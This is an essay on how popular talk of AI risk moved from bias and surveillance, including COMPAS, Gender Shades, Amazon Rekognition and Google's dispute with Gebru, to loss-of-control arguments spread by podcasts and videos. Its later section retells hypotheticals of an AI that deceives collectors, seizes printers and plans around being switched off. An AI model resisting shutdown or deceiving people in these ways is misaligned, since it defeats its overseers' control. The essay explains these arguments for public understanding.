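# How popular discussion of AI risk moved from bias and surveillance to catastrophe, 2018 to 2024

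## AI ethics, AI safety and what each meant by risk

Between 2018 and 2024, the meaning of "AI risk" changed for much of the general public. Around 2018, news stories and podcasts that used the phrase were mostly about biased algorithms, facial recognition and unaccountable technology companies. By 2023, the phrase often meant that people might lose control of artificial intelligence, or that AI might kill everyone.

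These two accounts came from two groups of researchers and advocates. The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability, privacy and power in AI systems already in use. The AI safety community focuses on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control from increasingly capable AI. The two communities developed largely separately, with different founders and questions, though their members sometimes attended the same meetings.

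### Where the two communities came from

AI ethics drew on computer science, law and the social sciences. Computer scientists had run a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning for more than four years before it grew into a full conference, held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to ACM FAccT (the conference's name since 2020; in 2018 it was FAT\*). Its two best-paper awards show its range. One went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson for a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in software that sorts cases into two classes. The other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues for a case study of software that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to a maltreatment hotline. One attendee wrote in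 *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (2018) that "computer science conference" was only half the right description. Many of the committee chairs were law professors, and the first keynote speaker, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, argued that technology had become the new policy because institutions were handing more and more decisions to automated systems.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google launched the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November 2017. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford asks who gets insurance, who gets pulled out of the line at the airport, and who gets out of jail. She tied these decisions about people to power as much as to error, and the institute partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code*, wrote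 that day that almost no academic or corporate research existed on how AI affects society. Four years of workshops had already addressed the subject, so his claim was too strong, but few institutions were devoted to it.

AI safety is older than AI ethics as an organised cause, and it began with a technology that did not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving such a system human values would be a problem in its own right, and most of the research turned to that problem. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety, says the institute spent several years mainly writing for the public, influencing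 intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, before it made technical research its main focus in 2013.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. The institute lists existential risk, AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and effective altruism among the ideas it helped to start. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, became an early source of money and people for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. It covered nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI, and it soon began addressing a general audience. According to its *Our history*, its podcast dates from 2015 and *Slaughterbots*, its short film about autonomous weapons, from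 November 2017.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers shared at least one conference, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two professional societies of computer scientists opened in New Orleans in February 2018. Its sponsors included two organisations associated with AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Friday morning programme (AAAI/ACM, 2018) had an hour on value alignment, including a paper on "incorrigibility", the problem of machines that do not accept correction, followed by an hour on bias and fairness in the same room with the same chair. The call for papers from AAAI/ACM listed "Fairness and Transparency in AI systems" a few lines above "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". Ethics researchers also used the word "safety". The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) listed "safety and critical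 infrastructure" as one of the AI Now Institute's four domains, beside labour, bias and rights.

### The terms

*Present harms* are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful arrest and labour exploitation. One source of these harms is *algorithmic bias*, which means systematic errors or outcomes of an automated system that disadvantage particular groups. A program that misjudges everyone at random is a bad program but not a biased one, because its errors aren't systematic.

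*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control. It includes *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Loss of control is one way AI could cause harm, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how severe the harm is. A terrorist group that used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control. A catastrophe that killed millions would not be existential if humanity recovered.

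### One hiring system, two descriptions

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) cites hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities as one of many harms documented long before generative AI became common. In a hypothetical case, a company ranks job applicants with software that learned from records of its past hires, most of them men. From 100 men and 100 women who are no less qualified, the software shortlists 30 men and 15 women.

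Someone from AI ethics would say the danger is the discrimination itself, which harms women who need work now and recurs at every employer that buys the software. They would hold responsible the company that chose the software, the vendor that sold it, and perhaps a legislature that let both companies keep its workings secret. The remedy might be an independent audit, a right to an explanation and an appeal, or a ban. Some in this community would add that a shortlist of 22 men and 22 women would not resolve the problem, because nobody asked the applicants whether a machine should judge them.

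Someone from AI safety would more likely treat the software as a small example of a general fault. The company wanted good employees, but the software learned to find people who resemble past employees. This gap is more tolerable in a ranking program because a manager can switch it off, so the worry is about later systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) outlines the argument that as AI systems grow more capable, they will gain agency, meaning the ability to pursue longer-term goals through many steps without supervision. Their goals are likely to conflict with human interests, partly because developers already struggle to specify what they want, and partly because resources are useful for almost any goal, so very different systems would all have reason to gather them. A system with enough capability and the wrong goal might then resist correction. On this account,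 the developers of the most capable systems are responsible, and the remedies are alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, and rules such as licences for the largest training runs.

Each description is a *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do. The two speakers can agree on the facts about the shortlist, but a worried listener who accepts the ethics frame will look to the employer and the employment regulator, while one who accepts the safety frame will look to a handful of AI laboratories. A podcast host or film-maker who chooses a frame is therefore also choosing whom to hold responsible.

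### What "AI safety" covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what makes research AI safety research, and they distinguish three conceptions of the field. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so an audit of the hiring software plainly counts. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems, so the audit is excluded or marginal. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in a built system, estimates their likelihood and manages them. The audit might qualify under this conception, but the philosophical argument about goals and resources would not, which is awkward because much of the field grew from that argument.

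Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception. They think many researchers would endorse it if asked, but that practice is often narrower. This is a problem because it affects whose research gets priority and which experts governments listen to when they write rules. Their proposal is about how people ought to use the term "AI safety", and it is a good one as far as harm is concerned. As they acknowledge, it does not cover all of AI ethics, because questions about power and legitimacy are not always questions about harm. For example, an applicant may deserve an explanation even when giving one prevents no future harm.

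The disagreement also appears in policy. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed mainly at AI models that could cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. The hiring software could fail the Blueprint's standard while causing harm far below the bill's threshold. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough that groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. Because the concept is loose, people can also contest it in public, as Vice President Kamala Harris did around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Speaking of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

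The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed over time. A founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. The writer sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by widening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The wider meaning caught on so well that some of them later coined "AI existential safety" to get the narrower one back. By 2021 "alignment" had become the more popular label for technical work on existential risk. "AI safety" has since drifted back towards its catastrophic sense, and some organisations have switched to "AI security" after political opponents tied "safety" to "wokeness". This is one insider's memory, and other participants may date the changes differently. But it suggests that counting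 uses of "AI safety" is a risky way to measure public debate, since the phrase may mean quite different things in a 2016 article and a 2023 one.

### The first wave, 2014 and 2015

The public heard warnings of AI catastrophe years before 2023. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that AI systems far more capable than people could threaten human existence. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

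In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 researchers, executives and other experts to Puerto Rico. The institute's open letter from the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is milder than the headlines. It refers to huge potential benefits and to avoiding "potential pitfalls", which may help explain why it gathered more than 11,000 signatures. Musk gave $10 million for research. The institute's own review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), counts nearly 300 applications for the money and 37 teams that won a share of the first $7 million. It also lists coverage by outlets including the BBC and the *Financial Times*.

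It is harder to say how far this concern spread beyond a few famous people. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, gathered more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2016, and paid three online workers to read each one and mark the hopes and fears in it. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as large in the study's most recent years as in the 1980s. But the researchers found only 231 mentions in total, and they counted generously, including any paragraph in which at least one of the three workers saw the fear. (When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the included paragraphs did not belong.) Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. So the first wave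 of concern existed but was small, at least in that newspaper, and the open letters of spring 2023 were partly a return to what Hawking and Musk had already said.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2024

- **May 2014:** The Future of Life Institute holds its launch at MIT. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* the same year.
- **October and December 2014:** Musk, then Hawking, warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence.
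- **January 2015:** Researchers meet in Puerto Rico and sign an open letter on beneficial AI.
- **January 2017:** A follow-up meeting produces the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI governance.
- **November 2017:** Crawford and Whittaker launch the AI Now Institute.
- **February 2018:** AIES and FAT\* hold their first conferences, three weeks apart.
- **2020:** FAT\* becomes FAccT.
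- **2022:** The White House issues its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- **November 2023:** The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- **April 2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes, after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty.
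- **September 2024:** SB 1047 nears a final decision in California.

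## How bias and surveillance became the popular account of AI risk, 2018 to 2021

In May 2016, almost two years before the AI ethics community held its first full conference, the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that used stories about people to show a statistical pattern in software. It opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, with a friend, then dropped them when a woman came running. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS, a program that courts in several states used to predict reoffending, gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

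ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who faced new charges within two years. The scores were based on 137 questions, none of them about race. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of the Black defendants as lower risk, compared with 47.7% of the white defendants.

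Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis, arguing that a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. That claim and ProPublica's findings can both be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will be rearrested, and 30 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group are rearrested, so its flags are equally reliable for both. But it has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who were not rearrested (40%), and only 8 of 70 in the second (11%). Alexandra Chouldechova, whose study of child-protection software later won an award at FAT\*, proved in 2017 that if two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both must have different false positive rates for the two groups, different false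 negative rates, or both.

Which kind of equality matters most is a moral question. General readers probably remembered Borden and Prater better than the trade-off. The story led some readers to act, including Sneha Revanur, a California teenager who founded the youth group Encode Justice in 2020.

### Gender Shades, from test to headline

The best-known finding of the period began with an art project. Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was building a mirror that would overlay other faces on her own. Its software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask, as Kendall recounts in *‘Coded Bias’ Exposes the Tech Made without Women and People of Color*.

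Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) followed up that experience in *Gender Shades* by testing how well three commercial products labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, where Timnit Gebru was then a researcher, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. The two existing collections of test photographs they examined were unsuitable for comparing groups, because 80% to 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

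Share of faces that each product labelled with the wrong sex, in the 2017 test (%):

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could honestly have advertised the figures in the first column. The other columns show that most of the errors were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good, even quality and the legislators had a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

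Buolamwini sent the companies the paper, with their names removed, on 19 December 2017. About seven weeks later she released it with the names included, along with a video and a website. Lohr (2018), in *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, covered it in the *New York Times* on 9 February, two weeks before she presented it at a conference. Regional papers also ran the article. The Bend Bulletin's reprint, *Facial recognition technology is accurate — if you’re a white man* (2018), has most of the elements that later coverage repeated. It tells the story of the mask, connects the error rates to hiring, lending and policing, and cites an estimate that police face recognition networks included 117 million American adults. Buolamwini's TED talk on the subject already had more than 940,000 views.

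The headline went further than *Gender Shades*, which tested how well three products guessed people's sex, not whether they could recognise anyone. An error in guessing sex would not lead to a wrongful arrest. Other evidence, though, showed that the headline described the technology fairly well. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition systems of the kind police used were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported on its test of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, which Scientific American describes in *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. When the task was to confirm that two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

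### What the companies did

IBM told Buolamwini that it would soon release a service nearly ten times as accurate on darker-skinned women. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve its software, and Megvii did not reply. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap in Microsoft's error rates between its best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. With every answer counted, the rate was 17%.

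A graduate student's paper had got three large companies to change their products in half a year. IBM then released a large and varied collection of face images for fairness research, taken from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing they would end up in a face recognition dataset. Someone who objected to bias might welcome the collection, but someone who objected to surveillance would see IBM taking more people's faces. The popular account usually treated the two complaints as one, though they can call for opposite remedies.

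The 2018 retest also included Amazon, which *Gender Shades* had left out. Amazon's software mislabelled the sex of 31% of the darker-skinned women tested. Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex and matching a person's identity are different tasks, but other AI researchers thought this didn't address the problem. In 2019 a group that included researchers at rival companies publicly criticised Amazon's response, as Computerworld reported in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

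### Congress, the police and Robert Williams

Amazon was by then the main target of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In May 2018 the ACLU published documents showing that the company was marketing its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police forces. In June campaigners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations to Amazon's headquarters, demanding that it stop selling the service to police. Nineteen investor groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, with the same demand, and employees sent their own letter three days later.

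The ACLU then ran a test that newspapers could easily explain. It used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the face of every sitting member of the House and Senate. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the test cost $12.33 and produced 28 false matches. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who held 20% of the seats. That is about 11 people, where a proportional share would be five or six, though the sample is small. The civil rights leader John Lewis was among those falsely matched.

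The dispute that followed was about the confidence threshold above which Rekognition reports a match, which the ACLU had left at Amazon's default of 80%. Amazon said on the day of the test that it advised police to use 95%, and the next day that the right figure was 99%. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* pointed out that a 2017 guide to searching arrest photographs, which Amazon had written with an Oregon sheriff's office, used 85%. Amazon was surely right that a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false matches. But its argument also implied that the product was unsafe for police work at its default setting, and that safety depended on each police department knowing to change it.

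From the start, the ACLU also objected to face surveillance for reasons other than inaccuracy. Snow argued that it could frighten people away from protests and places of worship, and that an identification, "whether accurate or not", could deprive people of their freedom. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were among the first cities to restrict or ban government use of the technology.

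In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the pause, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Two years of campaigning had made these decisions more likely, but the timing suggests that the protests were decisive. The promises were also narrower than they sounded. ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* noted later that month that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had said whether it would keep selling to federal agencies such as the FBI.

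That press release was about Robert Williams, whose case gave the subject a named victim. Someone had stolen five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. According to WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020), detectives ran a grainy image from the security video through face recognition software, which matched it to Williams. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020), published in the *New York Times* on 24 June, opened with this scene. Police held him for nearly 30 hours, according to the ACLU.

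Buolamwini and Gebru had described this harm in 2018, when they wrote that someone could be "wrongfully accused of a crime" after software misread security footage. Williams's case was evidence that this happened, though one case cannot show how often. The software was not the only thing that failed. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises his lawsuit, which alleged that a detective left important facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had neither a policy on face recognition nor training in its dangers. The company pauses would not have helped Williams, because the Michigan State Police used software from DataWorks Plus, a much less famous vendor. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and agreeing to change how its officers use the technology.

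### A documentary, podcasts and a poem

*Coded Bias*, a documentary by the American director Shalini Kantayya, combines Buolamwini's research and the campaign against face recognition in one story. Kantayya came to the subject through Buolamwini's TED talk and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The film begins with the white mask and follows Buolamwini to Washington. It also shows police in Britain stopping and searching a 14-year-old boy in school uniform after cameras wrongly matched him to a suspect, and follows a woman in China who likes the convenience of face recognition. Kantayya called AI bias "one of the biggest civil rights issues of our time" in an interview quoted in Sloan Film Summit's *Case Study* (2022).

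The film reached its audience in stages. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020, and in November it opened in more than 80 independent cinemas' online programmes, because the pandemic had closed the real ones. Public television broadcast it on 22 March 2021, according to ITVS's *Coded Bias* (2021), and Netflix released it worldwide in April. At the premiere Buolamwini pushed the discussion beyond error rates, saying that people should also ask of any such system, "Should this exist?" Viewers therefore met both complaints, that the technology fails on some faces and that it would threaten liberty even if it worked on all of them. (*The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media featuring former technology workers from the Center for Humane Technology, had reached Netflix seven months earlier.)

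Podcasts covered the same ground at greater length. *In Machines We Trust*, which the magazine *MIT Technology Review* launched in August 2020 with Jennifer Strong as host, began with four episodes on face recognition. In the first, Williams and his wife described his arrest. In the second, Strong interviewed the head of Clearview AI, which had built a huge face database from photographs on the web, and her own face turned out to be in it. The *Radical AI Podcast*, which the graduate students Dylan Doyle-Burke and Jessie Smith started the same year, was more academic, with long conversations with researchers such as Gebru, who spoke about racial representation in the field, and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who studies how new technology can reproduce old discrimination. In both series, the danger came from identifiable institutions, usually companies or police departments, and the people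 harmed could speak for themselves.

Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, combined research with art and lobbying. In her 2018 video poem *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, commercial products misread the faces of Michelle Obama, Oprah Winfrey and Serena Williams. Late that year the league and a Georgetown University law centre launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to promise, among other things, not to let their face software contribute to lethal force or secret government surveillance. The largest vendors did not sign. The league reports in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that campaigners and lawyers have used the Gender Shades paper to fight face recognition, and that more than 3,400 later works cite it. In 2023 the league gave Robert Williams its first Gender Shades Justice Award.

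### Gebru and Google

Until late 2020, the typical story was about an outsider who exposed a fault in a product. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google made the critic an insider. Gebru led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In the autumn of 2020, she and several co-authors submitted a paper about the risks of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Google used such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked them to explain the decision and said that if they didn't, she would arrange a date to leave.

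On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. Whichever account of Gebru's departure is right, Google sold language models and had tried to keep its own ethics researchers' names off a paper criticizing them. A year after leaving, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to do this kind of research outside the large companies.

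The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021. It argues first that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change often speak languages the models do not serve. Its second argument is that even a vast sample of the internet is unrepresentative, because some groups write far more of it than others, and filters meant to remove obscenity can also remove text by gay and transgender people. It adds that once a dataset is too large for anyone to document, nobody can tell what a model has learned from it.

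The third argument gave the paper its name. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model strings words together from statistics about how they combine, with no connection to meaning, and that people naturally read meaning into fluent text. To illustrate the harm, they cite an older translation failure, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Critics disputed the claim about meaning from the start, and what language models have done since makes it hard to defend as a limit on their abilities. The paper's arguments about cost, data and documentation do not depend on that claim.

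The paper recommends documenting data, budgeting to select it carefully, and considering who might be harmed before building a model. It does not discuss extinction or loss of control. Yet it made large language models a subject of public controversy almost two years before ChatGPT, and it framed them as an ethical issue for which a powerful company was responsible.

### How dominant was this account?

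The filmmakers behind *Coded Bias* thought the public still associated AI with science fiction more than with bias and surveillance. "Too often, artificial intelligence is seen as the stuff of distant, science-fiction futures," Kantayya said in PBS's *"Coded Bias" Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She said elsewhere that she had known AI only from such stories before making the film. Meredith Broussard, a researcher who appears in it, complained that people imagined the Terminator when the reality was "just math". The film itself uses Hollywood clips to hold the audience's attention.

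The most systematic evidence of this kind is in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022). In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 25 scholars, in fields from computing to literature, about which stories of AI were common and which were missing. Many named superintelligence, killer robots and machine uprisings, with *The Terminator* as the favourite example. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from more useful discussion. One said that the books of Nick Bostrom and of Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told "wonderful stories" that made catastrophe easy to talk about without showing that it was the greatest risk. People were therefore already complaining that extinction distracts from present harms well before the open letters of 2023.

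However, the same scholars named surveillance and privacy as a dominant story, and several brought up the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Chubb and colleagues state that their study records what experts believed about public narratives and does not measure the narratives themselves. The interviewers also asked about "dominant" stories, which encourages people to name the ones that annoy them. Academics who often have to correct the Terminator picture of AI are likely to overestimate how common it is in public discussion.

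The two impressions are compatible if they are about different things. Films shaped what people pictured when they heard "artificial intelligence", while reporters and campaigners covering real systems wrote about Amazon, Detroit and Google. Almost all of Chubb's interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and a film-goer in 2019 could enjoy a machine uprising without thinking that a legislature should do anything about it. The evidence suggests that between 2018 and 2021 bias and surveillance were the AI dangers most often presented to the public as real, with a culprit and a remedy, though they did not dominate popular culture.

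## How podcasts, videos and nonprofits explained loss of control before ChatGPT

While newspapers reported on face recognition, a much smaller audience was hearing that people might one day lose control of AI. They heard it in podcasts that ran for hours and in YouTube videos about technical papers. Donations and grants paid for most of these channels, and several of the people behind them hoped that some listeners would go and work on the problem.

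### The podcasts

The *80,000 Hours Podcast* began in June 2017. The nonprofit behind it gives career advice and belongs to the effective altruism movement, so the show was for people deciding what to do with their careers. About four years later, in an interview that 80,000 Hours released, host Rob Wiblin attributed the show's origin to laziness, since he was already interviewing experts for articles and publishing the recordings was less work than writing.

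Episodes could last three, four or five hours. Keiran Harris, the producer, reasoned that a guest with a practised 60-minute routine would have to say something new in the third hour. Guests could read the questions beforehand and cut anything they regretted. Wiblin thought this made them more candid, and it probably did. But it also meant that guests who argued that AI could cause a catastrophe rarely faced a determined opponent. Wiblin would usually object once, let the guest reply and leave listeners to judge. He had never staged a debate, which he attributed partly to "a degree of cowardice on my part".

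In an October 2018 episode, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a future in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems. In this scenario, people could lose control without a machine uprising if the systems that ran companies and advised governments pursued something slightly different from what people wanted. He was working on ways to supervise systems too capable for one person to check, by giving that person other AI systems as assistants.

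The Future of Life Institute, which had been podcasting since 2015, added a series on AI alignment in 2018 for listeners who wanted to follow the research. That December its guest was Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who explained inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A machine that observes someone losing at chess could infer that the person wanted to lose, unless it already has some information about how people make mistakes.

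Shah was also an early guest on AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which Daniel Filan launched in December 2020. It had the narrowest audience of all, since listeners had to be able to follow a conversation about a research paper. Filan posts full transcripts and asks each guest how their work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Filan was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) lists three CHAI researchers as his first three guests.

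One AXRP guest, Adam Gleave, had experimented on simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play simple sports, such as taking and saving penalties. Gleave and his colleagues trained a new goalkeeper to exploit a skilled striker. It won without trying to block the ball, by collapsing into odd positions on the ground that made the striker play badly. The result showed that a system that looks competent in ordinary tests can fail absurdly when something searches for its weaknesses. Most AXRP episodes covered similarly narrow problems rather than human extinction. The twelfth, *AI Existential Risk with Paul Christiano*, discussed existential risk more generally, with a guest whom regular listeners to *80,000 Hours* already knew.

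Lex Fridman, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached many more people. His show started in 2018 as the *Artificial Intelligence Podcast*, a series of long interviews for anyone curious about AI that covered loss of control among many other subjects. In December 2018 he interviewed Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell often compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

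### Robert Miles and the stamp collector

Robert Miles was working towards a doctorate in computer science when he began appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. He told Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that the channel he later started himself had a thousand subscribers before its videos had a thousand views, because Computerphile viewers signed up without watching anything.

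In his best-known Computerphile example, a stamp collector connects an AI system to the internet and gives it the single goal of obtaining as many stamps as possible within a year. The system starts by bidding in online auctions. It then finds a better plan, which is to trick other collectors into posting their stamps, and later a better one still, which is to take over the world's printers. Eventually it works out that people contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, the same elements as paper. The system becomes dangerous by getting better at finding plans, without malice or any change of goal.

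Miles gave a more careful version of the argument to Greenberg (2021), in *AI Safety and Solutions*. A program that plays the board game Go better than any person is harmless because it can act only on the board. If its goals turn out to be wrong, someone can switch it off and adjust them. A general system would act in the same world as its owners, so it would treat being switched off as another event to plan around, like an opponent's move. The argument assumes, as Miles said openly, that the system has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is about whether AI systems will do this.

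Some of Miles's technical videos had close to a million views by then, which astonished Greenberg. Miles didn't depend on YouTube for income, so he could ignore the incentive to upload frequently and discard videos that weren't good enough. He also thought his colleagues underrated video, and making it meant accepting "a bit of a status hit". He said people who have watched a video about a book tend to cite the book, so video has more influence than people acknowledge.

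Miles also narrates Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that presents similar ideas in cartoons, for viewers who might never watch a three-hour interview. One of its films adapts a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky about creatures who care most about heaping pebbles in correct numbers. Some of them assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps too. Viewers, who don't care about pebbles, can see why this is wrong and are left to wonder why a machine would care about people.

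### From audience to workforce

Harris compared each *80,000 Hours* episode to a raffle ticket, because most listeners came for entertainment but any episode might introduce the cause that someone ended up working on. After a couple of years, a listener might think, "Maybe that AI stuff is something I should work on." One episode explained how to become a machine learning engineer, and interviews usually ended with practical advice. Wiblin said donors' money made it possible to include such material even if only six people could use it. Harris said many people had changed careers directly because of the show. Neither gave a number, and Wiblin noted that those people had often also read the website or met other effective altruists, so the podcast's own effect is unknown.

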